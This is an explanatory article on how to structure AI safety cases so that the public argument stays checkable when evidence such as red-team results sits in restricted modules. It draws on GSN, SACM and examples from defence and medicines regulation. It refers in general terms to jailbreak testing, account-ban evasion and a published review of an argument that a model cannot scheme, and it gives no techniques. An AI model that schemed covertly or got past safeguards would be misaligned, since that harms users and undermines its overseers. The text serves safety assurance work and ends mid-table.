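# Safety Cases with Restricted Modules: Keeping the Public Argument Checkable When Evidence Is Withheld

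## Safety cases and the problem of withheld evidence

A safety case is an organised argument, together with the evidence behind it, for the claim that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. The idea comes from engineering, where whoever builds or runs a reactor, an aircraft or an oil platform may have to persuade a regulator that it is safe. A British defence standard calls for the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The same phrase appears in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online guidance for its project teams. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides the definition into four components: an argument, evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, so a developer has not yet argued that a system is safe by showing only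 that its design follows a standard or that testers used the best techniques available.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) links the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Rail, aviation, medicine, car making and defence now use safety cases too. AI developers adopted them later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda in 2024.

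Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not all of the practice behind it. In the older industries, a safety case is developed alongside the system, from first design to scrapping, whereas in AI it tends to be a justification written when the model is ready to deploy. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the document only rubber-stamps a decision. Rubber-stamping is easier when outsiders cannot read part of the safety case.

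Some parts of a safety case will also be closed to outsiders. Different readers have always seen different amounts of detail. ASEMS recommends a concise summary for the person who approves the report and far more technical detail for a regulator. Either of them can, in principle, ask for the rest, but a member of the public usually cannot. For AI systems that millions of people use, the public is one of the audiences that the argument has to persuade.

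### The parts of an argument

Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a system of linked boxes that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), sets out the current rules.

This section uses one small example, simplified from the top level of the safety case in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low.

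| Element | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, stated as a sentence that can be true or false | "The assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of this harm above the threshold." |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | "Argue that one route to harm matters, that the safeguards block it, and that they will last." |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | "Results of the safeguard tests" |
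| Context | Definitions, scope or conditions | "The assistant as customers reach it through the developer's own service" |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | "A novice has less than $30,000 to spend." |
| Justification | The author's reason for a claim or a step | "The developer's safety framework sets the threshold at this level." |
| Undeveloped goal | A claim for which the author has given no argument, with a hollow diamond beneath it | "The safeguards will stay in place and stay effective throughout the deployment." |

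Three goals support the top one. *Route* is the claim that the assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one known path. *Barrier* is the claim that, with the safeguards working, help along that path does not raise the risk above the threshold. *Upkeep* is the undeveloped goal in the last row of the table.

Arrows with solid heads run from each goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. By drawing the top goal over Route, Barrier and Upkeep, the developer asserts, perhaps wrongly, that the three together are enough to establish it. SCSC says in the standard that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument, but lets a reader see what the author is relying on and object. Context usually gets too little attention. It applies to everything beneath the goal to which the author attaches it, so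 a reader who misses one context box can misread a whole branch.

### What developers hold back, and why

The problem first arises with the Barrier claim. To support it, the developer in the example has experts write a set of harmful requests, then pays a red team to look for ways past the safeguards and get those requests answered. The results include how many requests each tester got answered and how long it took. Another team looks for ways around account bans and identity checks. The developer uses these findings to estimate how much effort a real attacker would need to get past the safeguards, and how much risk remains.

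Much of this material is harmless to publish. Clymer and colleagues describe their safeguards openly. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens inputs and outputs with classifiers, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of new jailbreaks (inputs that get past the safeguards), and updates its models every 24 hours. An attacker would learn little from this list, but a great deal from the jailbreaks that worked, the answers they drew out, or the method a tester used to open a new account after a ban. The better the red team, the more dangerous its notes are to publish, so a developer with weak tests can disclose more of its evidence than one with strong tests.

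Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, accept that developers may legitimately restrict details that would help an intruder, such as the layout of internal infrastructure, the workings of sensitive monitors and the security settings of a particular deployment. They also list proprietary evaluation assets, although publishing a trade secret mainly hurts its owner. The GSN standard likewise lets a supplier conceal the inside of its argument to protect intellectual property. Outsiders have more reason for suspicion when evidence is withheld to protect intellectual property, because they cannot tell from the omission whether a company is protecting a valuable test or hiding a poor score.

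Classified facts are the third kind of sensitive evidence, and the defence sector has long experience with them. 5 Essex, a barristers' chambers, describes a freedom of information case in which a Mr Burt asked for a nuclear safety regulator's annual assurance report and for passages missing from another defence safety body's report. The tribunal let the Ministry of Defence refuse on grounds of national security, defence and international relations. Judge Hughes remarked that the ministry's position was essentially that of any business that has given its regulator confidential information. State secrets may therefore differ less from trade secrets than they seem to, at least for the regulator.

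Facts that are not secret individually can reveal a secret when combined. In an October 2017 memo quoted by The Ferret, a Scottish news outlet, the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, warned officials that information "unarguably unclassified in isolation" could help an adversary put together a more highly classified picture. This matters more for safety cases than for most documents because a safety case exists to connect facts. Its author has to consider what those connections reveal, as well as what each fact reveals by itself.

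Secrecy is still the exception. ASEMS says project teams should keep unclassified safety documents ready for inspection by regulators, other departments and authorised public representatives. It also says ministers are expected to seek an exemption only on strong evidence that disclosure would seriously compromise national security or operations.

### Omission, redaction and planned separation

Suppose the developer decides that nobody outside may see the red-team results. It can leave them out without saying so, write the full document and black out the dangerous passages, or decide before writing to put this evidence in a separate part and refer to it in the public text.

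The first option is silent omission, in which the developer deletes Barrier and everything beneath it, then trims the strategy to match. The public now sees a top goal that rests on Route and Upkeep. The drawing breaks no rule of the notation, and the gap is easy to miss. Upkeep is the claim that the safeguards will *stay* effective, so readers will tend to assume that someone has already shown them to be effective, although nobody has done so publicly. The only sign of incompleteness is the hollow diamond under Upkeep, which draws attention to the wrong goal.

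A careful reader might still notice that evidence is missing, but could not tell whether the developer never ran the tests, ran them and got a bad result, or got a good result and withheld it. Even a careful reader can miss smaller omissions. If the developer keeps Barrier but removes a context box recording that the testers never tried attackers with many accounts, the public claim looks stronger than the private one, and readers cannot infer the missing limit from the diagram.

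Barrett and colleagues, a team of six, spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They looked for the documents that normally accompany a safety case, such as an analysis of hazards and a set of targets for reducing risk. DeepMind had not published them, and the reviewers could not tell whether they existed, so they spent part of their time building substitutes. They do not accuse the company of hiding anything. They object to "a public case that silently depends on unavailable private material", and they advise developers to say that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

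Redaction, the removal of passages from a finished document before publication, shows readers that something is missing but not what role it played in the argument. Editors choose cuts by looking for dangerous words, so the cuts don't follow the argument's structure. A redaction in Barrier might cover the claim, half of its evidence, or the sentence that limits it. The published text of Fallon's memo mentions "hostile foreign intelligence services", then has a gap, then concludes that the ministry must tighten its practice. Readers can't tell whether the missing text described another adversary, an incident, or a qualification. An editor can repair much of this by describing each cut. Barrett and colleagues judge a case with clearly described redactions to be more useful than one whose redactions are not described, though still not fully open to public review. The question is a practical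 one because AI developers have already published risk reports with redactions.

With planned separation, the developer divides the argument before writing the text. The support for Barrier goes into a restricted module, a self-contained part of the safety case with its own claims, evidence and context. Only named people or bodies may read it. The public layer is everything that anyone may read. It includes Barrier, word for word, with a reference to the module that supports it (in GSN, this makes Barrier an "away goal").

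The reader can now see all three goals. Route has evidence that anyone can inspect, Barrier is supported in a named module with restricted access, and Upkeep has no support yet. The reader can ask whether Barrier is the right claim, whether the top goal would follow if Barrier were true, and who has seen the restricted evidence. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) contains much the same diagram, in which a system is safe if its functions A, B and C are safe. The argument for A is in another module, B is a claim that another module supports, and C carries the hollow diamond.

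Planned separation takes more work than redaction because the authors must settle the structure early and write a public text that makes sense alone. It also doesn't prevent abuse within a restricted module. Such a module can contain a bad argument or omit a test with unwelcome results, and its reference in the public layer will look the same as a reference to a sound one.

### From avionics to "need to know"

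Kelly was writing about integrated modular avionics, not secrecy. In these systems, an aircraft's functions share a set of computers, and engineers can change which function runs where. A conventional safety case treats the system as one fixed whole, so any rearrangement could mean reassessing the entire case. Bate and Kelly warned that this would cancel the flexibility and reduced rework that made the design attractive. The remedy was to divide the safety case into modules, so that engineers could change one and recheck only what depends on it.

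The cost of recertification gave industry a strong motive to try modular safety cases. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) reports that the companies in Britain's Industrial Avionics Working Group found that, for many changes, recertifying a system cost as much as certifying it the first time, or more. The group wrote a modular safety case for the software of a military aircraft's mission computer, alongside a conventional one to limit the risk to the project. One of its principles was "information hiding", which meant that other modules should see only the minimum they need, so that engineers can work out how far a change will spread. This purpose does not require hiding a module's contents from an assessor.

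By 2013 British weapons engineers were using the same boundaries to control who sees what. Auld (2013), in *A Safety Case Development Framework*, presented joint work by the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes and maintains the country's nuclear warheads, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Their complaints about existing safety cases were mostly familiar ones, such as that they were too monolithic, hard to update and hard to connect with each other. But the framework was also meant to manage "need to know", the rule that people see only the sensitive material that their work requires. Auld lists "isolation and security" first among the benefits of modular safety cases and advises sharing only sufficient information in each layer of the framework. Teams define their modules in the third of six steps and write the arguments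 in the fourth, so they set the boundaries before they write the arguments that those boundaries may conceal.

This is a precedent, but a limited one. The slides name the benefit without reporting a trial of it, and the readers they mention are project teams and regulators, who can be given clearance to see more if a doubt arises. A public safety case for an AI system has readers who will never get that clearance. The main questions for them are whether the public layer holds together, so that its top claim would follow if every restricted module supported the claim that refers to it, and what they can conclude about the system's safety when they cannot open those modules.

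## Modules, away goals and interfaces in Goal Structuring Notation

Readers who cannot open a module depend on what its author shows at its interface. Kelly's 2001 report set out what the interface should show, and GSN's current rules derive from it. The current rules are less strict in several places, which matters more when a module is secret than when it is only separate.

### Kelly's seven-item interface

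In Kelly's account, a module sets out the objectives, argument, evidence and context for one aspect of the safety case. An author can partition a case vertically or horizontally. Vertical partitioning turns the claims of one argument into the objectives of another. For example, the claim in a system safety case that the software is safe becomes an objective of the software safety case. Horizontal partitioning makes one argument the assumed context of another. For example, the argument that engineers have dealt with every identified hazard assumes another module's argument that they have identified every hazard. If they missed one, the system may be dangerous even if the argument about the identified hazards is flawless.

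The developer in the misuse example makes a vertical cut when it moves the support for Barrier into a restricted module. Horizontal cuts are easier to overlook. For example, a second restricted module might argue that the experts' test requests resemble what a novice attacker would ask. That claim does not support any goal in the public layer, but the test results mean little if it is false.

Kelly therefore gives every module an interface, which lists what the module offers and what it needs:

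1. objectives that the module addresses
2. evidence presented in the module
3. context defined in the module
4. arguments that still need support from other modules
5. objectives addressed elsewhere on which the module relies
6. evidence presented elsewhere on which it relies
7. context defined elsewhere on which it relies

He compares this list to a method of specifying software in which a component guarantees a result if certain conditions hold. Item 1 is the guarantee and items 4 to 7 are the conditions. Someone who has the interface but not the module therefore has the author's statement that the module establishes specified claims if other modules supply the other claims, evidence and context it needs.

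Kelly fills in an interface for his diagram of a system with functions A, B and C. The module addresses one goal, that the system is acceptably safe, and presents no evidence. It defines one item of context, the system's safety-related functions, and leaves one goal, the safety of function C, still needing support. It relies on other modules to show that A is safe, that B is safe and that the functions are independent. A reader with only this interface can see that the module's conclusion depends on work done elsewhere.

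Kelly proposes a "grey box" interface for modules, rejecting a simpler "black box" that would hide everything inside. Authors may hide some goals as internal detail, but they must expose all the context and solutions, however deep in the argument. Otherwise two modules can rest on contradictory assumptions without anyone noticing. Kelly gives the Ariane V rocket as an example of how severe the effects can be when engineers reuse a component whose assumptions nobody has exposed.

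His rule allows more secrecy than it appears to. A GSN solution is only a reference to evidence, so the developer could list "Results of the jailbreak tests" without publishing any results. Some titles would reveal too much, but most probably would not.

### Away elements and the public decorator

Version 3 of the GSN standard, which SCSC published in May 2021, appears to be the current one. A footnote in it mentions a correction planned for the "next Version", but there is no mention of a version 4 on SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation* page or on the page of its *Assurance Cases Working Group (ACWG)*, which maintains the notation.

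The modular extension of Goal Structuring Notation has two kinds of diagram. An argument view shows the goals, strategies and evidence inside one module, and an architecture view shows only the modules and the arrows between them. Five elements of the argument view matter most here.

| Element | What it does | In the misuse example |
|---|---|---|
| Away goal | Repeats a claim from another module | Barrier, as it appears in the public layer |
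| Away solution | Repeats a reference to evidence in another module | "Results of the safeguard tests", cited from the restricted module |
| Away context | Repeats context from another module | The restricted module's citation of the public statement about which service the case covers |
| Module reference | Points to the whole argument in another module | The restricted module's name and a short description |
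| Public decorator | Marks an element that other modules may cite | A small module symbol on the original of Barrier, inside the restricted module |

In this setting, a "public" element is one that is available to other modules, as *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) explains. The term is misleading because two suppliers could exchange "public" goals under a confidentiality agreement without the general public ever seeing them.

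Every away element carries the original's identifier, its exact text and the name of the module it comes from. SCSC makes no provision for paraphrase, so the developer cannot keep a precise claim about particular attacks in the restricted module and cite it in the public layer as "the safeguards are effective". To publish the vaguer claim, the developer has to state it as a goal in the restricted module and argue for it there from the precise one. This is useful because a reviewer with access can then check whether the precise claim supports the vaguer one.

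An outsider learns much less from an away solution than from an away goal. SCSC requires solutions to be noun phrases that make no claim, so a reader who sees "Results of the safeguard tests" learns that a document exists but not what the developer thinks it proves.

SCSC also forbids authors to develop an away goal in the module that cites it. All the support must be in the module where the goal originates (contract modules, which join other modules together, are the exception). Suppose the developer is willing to publish some evidence for Barrier, such as a description of its classifiers. It cannot put this evidence beneath Barrier while Barrier is an away goal, but it can make Barrier an ordinary goal in the public layer and support it with two narrower claims, one argued in public and one cited from the restricted module. An author who draws an arrow to an away goal also asserts that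 the contexts on both sides are consistent.

Away goals can also justify a step of reasoning. Kelly's example is a reliability argument that infers one component's failure rate from experience with a similar component. A claim in another module, attached to the strategy as context, justifies the inference. If that module is restricted, outsiders can still read every goal, but not the developer's reasons for thinking that the lower goals are enough to establish the upper one.

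### Citing a goal and citing a module

In Kelly's diagram, function A has a reference to an entire module and function B has an away goal. The difference between these two kinds of reference matters mainly to readers who cannot open both modules.

SCSC defines a module reference to mean that the goal above it rests on the module's entire argument. The developer could keep Barrier as an ordinary public goal and draw the restricted module beneath it. Outsiders would then see the module's name, perhaps "Safeguard testing", and a description, but none of the claims inside it. If the module argued only that the safeguards stop novices who use a single account, outsiders could not see the mismatch with Barrier, and the diagram would still follow the rules. Under SCSC's guidance, a contract should connect the goal to the module in such cases, but this helps the public only if the developer publishes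 the contract.

An away goal commits the developer to a sentence that appears in both the public argument and the restricted module. Anyone with access to the module can compare the two texts in a few seconds and report a difference. Away goals are therefore almost always the better choice for restricted modules, and bare module references are best kept for overview diagrams.

### What an interface has to show

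According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a slide summary of the changes, Version 3 of the standard added an explicit definition of the module interface, and a module may publish several interfaces with different scopes for different parties.

Each module has a default interface. Its contents resemble Kelly's list, with some differences.

| | Kelly's interface | Default interface in version 3 |
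|---|---|---|
| Identity | The module's name | Identifiers and descriptions of the module and the interface, with configuration information |
| Goals the module addresses | Those that the author chooses to publish | Every goal with the public decorator |
| Goals that need support | All | All those awaiting a contract, and any others without a declared source of support |
| Context | All context in the module | All context, assumptions and justifications in scope for the goals listed, plus any other context marked public |
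| Evidence | All solutions in the module | Solutions marked public |
| Dependencies | Away goals, away solutions and away context | Every away element, plus references to modules and contracts and the goals that these support |

The row on evidence departs most clearly from the grey box. An author who marks no solution as public can publish a default interface that lists no evidence. An outsider would see Barrier and its context but could not tell how many tests supported it.

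The rules in the context row also differ in how clearly they cover context attached to lower goals. SCSC asks for everything in scope for a goal, which can include context inherited from higher goals. But context in GSN applies downwards. Suppose that Barrier rests on a lower goal about account bans, and that the developer attaches to this lower goal an assumption that attackers have only a few accounts. Read literally, SCSC's rule means the interface may omit this assumption because it is not in scope for Barrier, even though Barrier depends on it. SCSC does use the word "relevant", which a cautious author could read more broadly. Kelly's rule clearly includes the assumption because it covers context at every depth, so it is the safer choice for developers of restricted modules.

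Three clauses of the standard go beyond the default interface and come closest to permitting restricted modules. Clause 1:4.6.2 lets an author publish interfaces narrower than the default. The stated reasons include simplicity and controlling the exposure of details that neighbouring modules need but a higher-level argument does not. The developer could therefore prepare one interface for a government evaluator, listing every test, and another for the public that shows only Barrier and its context.

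Under Clause 1:4.6.4, a narrower interface should include all the related contextual elements for any goal it shows. This addresses the problem of the deleted context box. If the developer publishes Barrier, it should also publish the statement that Barrier covers only the developer's own service, and any assumption about the attacker's budget that applies to Barrier. The developer may still omit a goal together with its context.

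The context may itself be dangerous to publish. A limit such as "the tests did not cover attackers who use this technique" would be useful to an attacker. SCSC gives no exemption for such cases. The developer can restate the limit in more general terms, provided that the general version is still true and the restricted module uses it too. If that isn't possible, the developer has to withdraw the goal from the public interface or weaken the goal until it no longer needs the limit. All of these options are better than publishing the original claim without its limit.

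Clause 1:4.6.7 concerns modules that contain other modules. The restricted module might hold separate modules on jailbreaks, account bans and identity checks, and an attacker could learn from their names alone how the developer divides its defences. The outer module can "promote" an inner module's goal, which means listing that goal in its own interface. A default interface should keep a trace of where each promoted goal came from, but one published for a specific purpose need not, so the developer can hide the internal structure. Authors may also give a promoted goal a new identifier. With the structure hidden, outsiders cannot tell whether two published claims come from independent investigations or from the same one.

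However, clause 1:4.6.4 protects only context. The default interface also lists goals that still need support and dependencies on other modules, but no clause requires a narrower interface to keep either. A developer could publish Barrier with all its context while the restricted module contains, two levels down, an undeveloped goal, marked by a hollow diamond. Outsiders would think the claim was fully supported. Kelly regarded such goals as conditions on everything the module offers, and listed them for that reason. A public interface to a restricted module should at least state that unsupported goals remain, even where their wording has to stay secret.

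SCSC makes the module's author responsible for the accuracy of the interface. It also notes that whoever writes the overall argument may want to see as much of a module as possible, while the module's author may prefer to show little. In an aircraft project these are often different companies, and the buyer can refuse a module whose interface shows too little. An AI developer usually writes both the overall case and the restricted module, so no one involved has an interest in a fuller interface unless a regulator or an outside reviewer demands one.

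### What the notation cannot mark

The notation has no symbol for a module that exists but is restricted. An away goal looks the same whether the module it cites is public or restricted, so a reader can find out only by looking for the module.

GSN also has no field for the reason for a restriction. An author cannot give the reason in a justification attached to an away goal in an ordinary module, because SCSC's list of permitted connections does not allow it. The justification would have to be attached to the strategy or goal above, where readers could mistake it for a comment on the whole argument. The author could instead explain the restriction in the module's description, although GSN does not require descriptions to mention restrictions.

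GSN also has no levels of access. An element is either public, in the notation's sense, or not. An author can name one interface "regulator" and another "everyone", but the names have no defined meaning, and the standard provides no place to record who has received which interface. These omissions make sense because SCSC's interfaces are meant for companies that already know each other and can settle access by contract. A member of the public, however, has only the document.

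Without a dedicated mark, a developer may reach for one of three existing ones, and they make different statements.

| Mark | What the author states | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Undeveloped goal | The author has deliberately given no argument for this claim | Whether an argument exists anywhere |
| Goal awaiting a contract | The author intends another module to support this claim | Which module, and whether anyone has written it |
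| Away goal citing an unreadable module | A named module contains this exact claim, in a consistent context | Whether the support there is complete, and whether it is any good |

If the tests exist, marking the goal as undeveloped with a hollow diamond makes the developer's case look weaker than it is, because readers will reasonably treat the claim as unsupported. The second mark is for cases where the author has not yet settled or named the connection. Developers may be tempted to use it for secret evidence as well, because SCSC defines it as support through an "as-yet-undisclosed contract". Authors may leave the mark in place permanently and define the support in a higher-level diagram, so a reader without that diagram cannot tell unfinished work from withheld work.

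The away goal fits best because it commits the developer to having a particular claim in a particular module. For the same reason, it is also the most harmful when misused. If the original goal inside the restricted module is undeveloped, the away goal refers readers to an argument that nobody has written. The developer should then use the hollow diamond in the public argument too.

### What the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel adds

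An argument drawn as a GSN diagram can be converted to the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a data format from the Object Management Group (OMG), a standards consortium. SACM defines which kinds of object a safety case file may contain and how they may connect, so that different programs can exchange the file. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), by contributors to both standards, describes SACM as more expressive than GSN. At that time SACM had no graphical notation of its own, and the paper recommends drawing the argument in GSN and then converting it.

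In SACM, an assurance case package can hold argument packages, artifact packages, which describe the evidence, and terminology packages, which define the words. Each kind can have its own interface, which OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* compares to a public header file, the part of a program that lists what other programs may use. This division is more useful for restricted evidence than anything in GSN, because the developer could publish the interfaces for its argument and definitions while withholding the one for its evidence.

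The developer could also publish part of the evidence records, since an artifact package can store activities, participants, techniques and files as separate objects. For example, it might disclose that a named team carried out a red-team test but withhold the results file.

An interface contains citations to the elements the author has chosen to disclose, and each citation points to the original element inside the package. SACM also records the status of every claim. In OMG's version 2.3, a claim can be asserted, assumed, treated as axiomatic, cited from elsewhere, in need of support, or defeated by counter-evidence. There is no status for a claim that is supported but restricted.

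An interface has to cite the package it represents, and its entries cite elements inside that package. If the developer releases the interface but withholds the package, the reader's software cannot follow those citations. It would need an extra convention to distinguish a restricted target from a broken link.

SACM does let developers record that convention in "tagged values", pairs of a label and its content that can be attached to most elements. A developer could add labels for the access level, the reason for the restriction and the person to ask for permission. Other people's software would store these labels without interpreting them, so the developers and reviewers who use them would have to agree on their meaning.

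SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* gives rules for converting between the two standards, but some of these distinctions get lost in the conversion. In SACM, an undeveloped goal and a goal awaiting a contract both become claims that need support, and only a tag tells them apart. An away goal becomes a claim that cites another claim. A module reference becomes a reference to an artifact, as if the module were a document, and tells an outsider little. GSN's public decorator is kept only as another tag.

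A GSN model that follows SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) has no place for the interface that version 3 of the standard describes, or for a label that reads "restricted". The specification, which defines the data format for GSN models, came out two months after version 3 but still follows version 2. Its constraints exclude SACM's package interfaces and bindings, as well as the tagged values that could hold such a label.

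OMG is still revising SACM. Proposed changes to version 2.3 would rename the interface classes, and the standard's catalogue page, OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), lists a beta of version 2.4 dated September 2026. Only formally approved versions count for compliance, so a developer that builds a publishing process on SACM will probably have to rework parts of it.

### Well-formed arguments and software support

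A program can check a modular safety case only against exact rules for what makes one valid. SCSC supplies many of these rules. No goal may support itself, directly or through a chain of other goals. Two modules may support each other as long as this creates no circle. Identifiers must be unique within a module, and an away goal may cite only a goal in an interface that is directly visible to the citing module.

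Early versions of the standard left much of this ambiguous, especially for modules, and a 2015 mathematical account of modular GSN tried to remove the ambiguity. In that account, a module is well-formed if it joins the right kinds of element with the right kinds of link. To be well-scoped, it also may not cite its grandchildren (modules inside the modules it contains) or the children of its siblings. The rule could be relaxed, but that would lose some of the benefit of enclosing modules. Version 3 of the standard works similarly. If a restricted "Safeguards" module contains a "Jailbreaks" module, the public layer uses a goal from "Jailbreaks" by citing "Safeguards", which has to publish that goal in its own interface.

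Scope in this sense depends on a module's position in the structure, not on who may read it. A safety case can satisfy every formal condition even if all its evidence is in modules that no outsider can open. Checking these conditions is still useful because it catches citations of goals that do not exist, but the checking program needs access to the restricted module, or at least to an accurate interface for it.

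Few programs fully support interfaces. The free tool gsn2x follows version 3 and covers all of the core notation, but its *Standard support* page lists module interfaces, contracts, public decorators and interface connectors as unsupported. The research toolset AdvoCATE had a preliminary implementation of modular arguments by 2015. Another research tool, the Assurance Case Management Environment (ACME), stores safety cases as SACM models, so it can build on SACM's packages and citations.

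Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, used the ACME software on the safety case for an autonomous underwater vehicle. ACME followed links from the argument to the engineering files behind it, checked the case against those files and traced which parts of the argument a changed file would affect. An evaluator with an AI developer's whole safety case could run the same kind of check across the boundary between public and restricted modules, but the public could not, because the links would lead to files it does not have.

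Developers can publish an interface without good software support. Kelly's is a table of a dozen lines, which a developer could write in any word processor. Keeping the interface current is harder, because somebody has to remember to update the table when the restricted module changes. SCSC advises that a goal whose scope or context has changed may also need a new identifier to avoid confusion. An outsider who finds the same identifier and wording in two editions of the interface will assume that the claim still means the same thing.

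## Deciding what goes into a restricted module

Before publishing an interface, a developer has to decide which parts of the argument to put behind it. Restricting too much leaves the public with a list of assertions, but the developer also has to withhold enough to avoid helping attackers. Where the developer divides the argument matters more than how much material it hides.

### Three places to cut

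The lowest place to cut the argument is just below a reference to evidence, so that the restricted module holds only data. Suppose one branch under Barrier, the claim that the safeguards keep the risk low, ends in the goal "A banned user needs more than a day, on average, to regain access". Its solution is "Log of the account-ban tests". Outsiders can't read the log, but they can see that the evidence comes from tests rather than engineers' opinions. They can also object that a day is too short, or that the branch ignores people who already have several accounts. They only have to trust the developer about what the log shows.

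If the developer withholds everything beneath a higher claim, such as Barrier, readers lose the reasoning as well as the data. They can still see how Barrier supports the top goal, but not whether the developer considered their objections. This matters because outsiders can find mistakes in reasoning they can read, even without a laboratory or a security clearance.

The developer can also publish a claim but withhold some of its context, such as a definition, a limit of scope or an assumption. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, notes that people can interpret "acceptably secure" in different ways, so a security case needs context that defines the level of security it is meant to show. Barrier also depends on its context, which limits it to the assistant "as customers reach it through the developer's own service".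 If the developer withholds that limit, readers will reasonably assume that Barrier also covers copies of the assistant that other companies run.

| Where the developer cuts | What readers keep | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Beneath a reference to evidence | All claims, reasoning and context, and the titles of the evidence | The data, and so any check that the data support the lowest claim |
| Beneath a claim | The claim, its context and its role in the wider argument | The reasoning and lower claims as well as the data |
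| At the context | The wording of the claim, and perhaps its evidence | The meaning of the claim |

Hiding context does the most damage because readers don't notice that it's missing. Someone who can't see the test log knows this and can trust the claim less, but someone who can't see a limit on its scope thinks they have understood the claim. Most of the resulting misreadings favour the developer, since scope and assumptions usually narrow a claim. Publishing the evidence doesn't fix this, because a reader could misread the claim, check it against an accurate log, and find that the two agree.

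Sometimes, though, the context itself is secret. *Security-Informed Safety Case Approach to Analysing MILS Systems* (Netkachova, Müller and colleagues) analyses a gateway that controls the flow of data between aircraft applications with different security levels. The gateway's security policy may have to vary. The system might isolate the most safety-critical applications when the threat is high, or loosen the rules during a difficult flight so that trusted outsiders can send guidance to the pilots. Knowing when the rules loosen would help an attacker, but almost every claim about the gateway depends on which rules apply. As with any context that is dangerous to disclose, the developer then has to state the limit more generally, or weaken or withdraw the claim.

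### A procedure for drawing the boundary

The procedure below starts from the full argument, written for a reader with complete access.

1. Mark every goal, strategy, solution and item of context as publishable or not, judging each by its own words.
2. In each branch, find the lowest goal that the developer can state publicly without harm.
3. Cut beneath that goal and put everything below it in a restricted module.
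4. Find all the context below the cut that limits the goal, and move it up into the public layer.
5. Reread the public layer alone.

American officials do something like the first step whenever they write a secret document. *Identification and Markings*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), requires them to mark every portion separately, including titles, tables and charts. A secret sub-paragraph does not make its parent paragraph secret. Likewise, the account-ban log may be dangerous because it shows how testers opened new accounts, while the goal above it is harmless. But the whole document takes the highest marking of any portion, so one secret paragraph can make a long, otherwise harmless report secret. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which these rules implement, therefore requires officials to put a small amount of secret material in a classified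 addendum whenever practicable. A restricted module similarly allows the rest of a safety case to stay public.

The second step needs a definite meaning of "harm", so the author should be able to name who could do what with the sentence. The lowest harmless goal will be deeper in some branches than in others, so the boundary will be uneven.

If a safety case already has layers, the developer can use them as a first guess at what to restrict. Netkachova and colleagues divide their case into policy, architecture and implementation. One of their architectural claims is that all communication between domains of different security levels passes through the gateway. The implementation claims below it include that no error in a configuration file lets traffic bypass the gateway and that nobody has replaced the program files. A developer could probably publish the architectural claim and restrict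 the support for the implementation claims. But Netkachova and colleagues point out that some properties, including ones connected with newly found hazards, emerge only when engineers define and analyse the implementation. A boundary that follows the layers exactly could therefore hide something that the architectural claims depend on.

The fourth step is meant to catch such cases. Suppose a context box deep in the account-ban module records that the testers opened all their new accounts themselves and never bought one. The public goal omits this limit. The developer may not want to advertise the trade in stolen accounts, but it can add the words "if they open the new account themselves" to the goal. The author then has to check whether Barrier still follows from the narrower goal. If it doesn't, the argument had a gap before anyone thought about secrecy. If the limit can't be worded harmlessly,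 the author should go back to the second step and look for a higher goal that other evidence supports without the limit.

Someone who has never seen the restricted module should do the rereading, because the author will fill gaps from memory. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors suitable tests in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). A safety case should set out a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. It should have a clear scope, tied to the permission its author wants, and identify the key assumptions that carry over to later stages. Where there are several safety cases, the interfaces between them should be clear and the whole set should still demonstrate safety. In a public layer, each trail should end in evidence, in a named restricted module, or in an admission that the support is missing. If a trail ends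 in none of these, the author has cut in the wrong place or forgotten a reference.

### The active substance master file

European medicines regulators already use a similar division. A company that sells a medicine may buy the active substance from a separate manufacturer, which doesn't want to give its customer the recipe. The seller must still take responsibility for the quality of the medicine. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Active Substance Master File Procedure* (2018), the manufacturer divides its file into an applicant's part, which goes to both the seller and the regulators, and a restricted part, which goes only to the regulators.

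The applicant's part is confidential. Only the seller may read it, and nobody may pass it on without the manufacturer's written consent. Its readers are experts with a supply contract, who can ask questions that a member of the public can't. Like readers of a public layer, though, they have to rely on a product without seeing exactly how it was made.

The agency therefore bases the minimum content on what the reader has to do. The applicant's part must always contain enough for the seller to take full responsibility for judging whether the specification (the tests and limits the substance has to meet) controls the substance's quality well enough for the medicine in question.

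| Topic | Applicant's part | Restricted part |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and properties of the substance | Full | |
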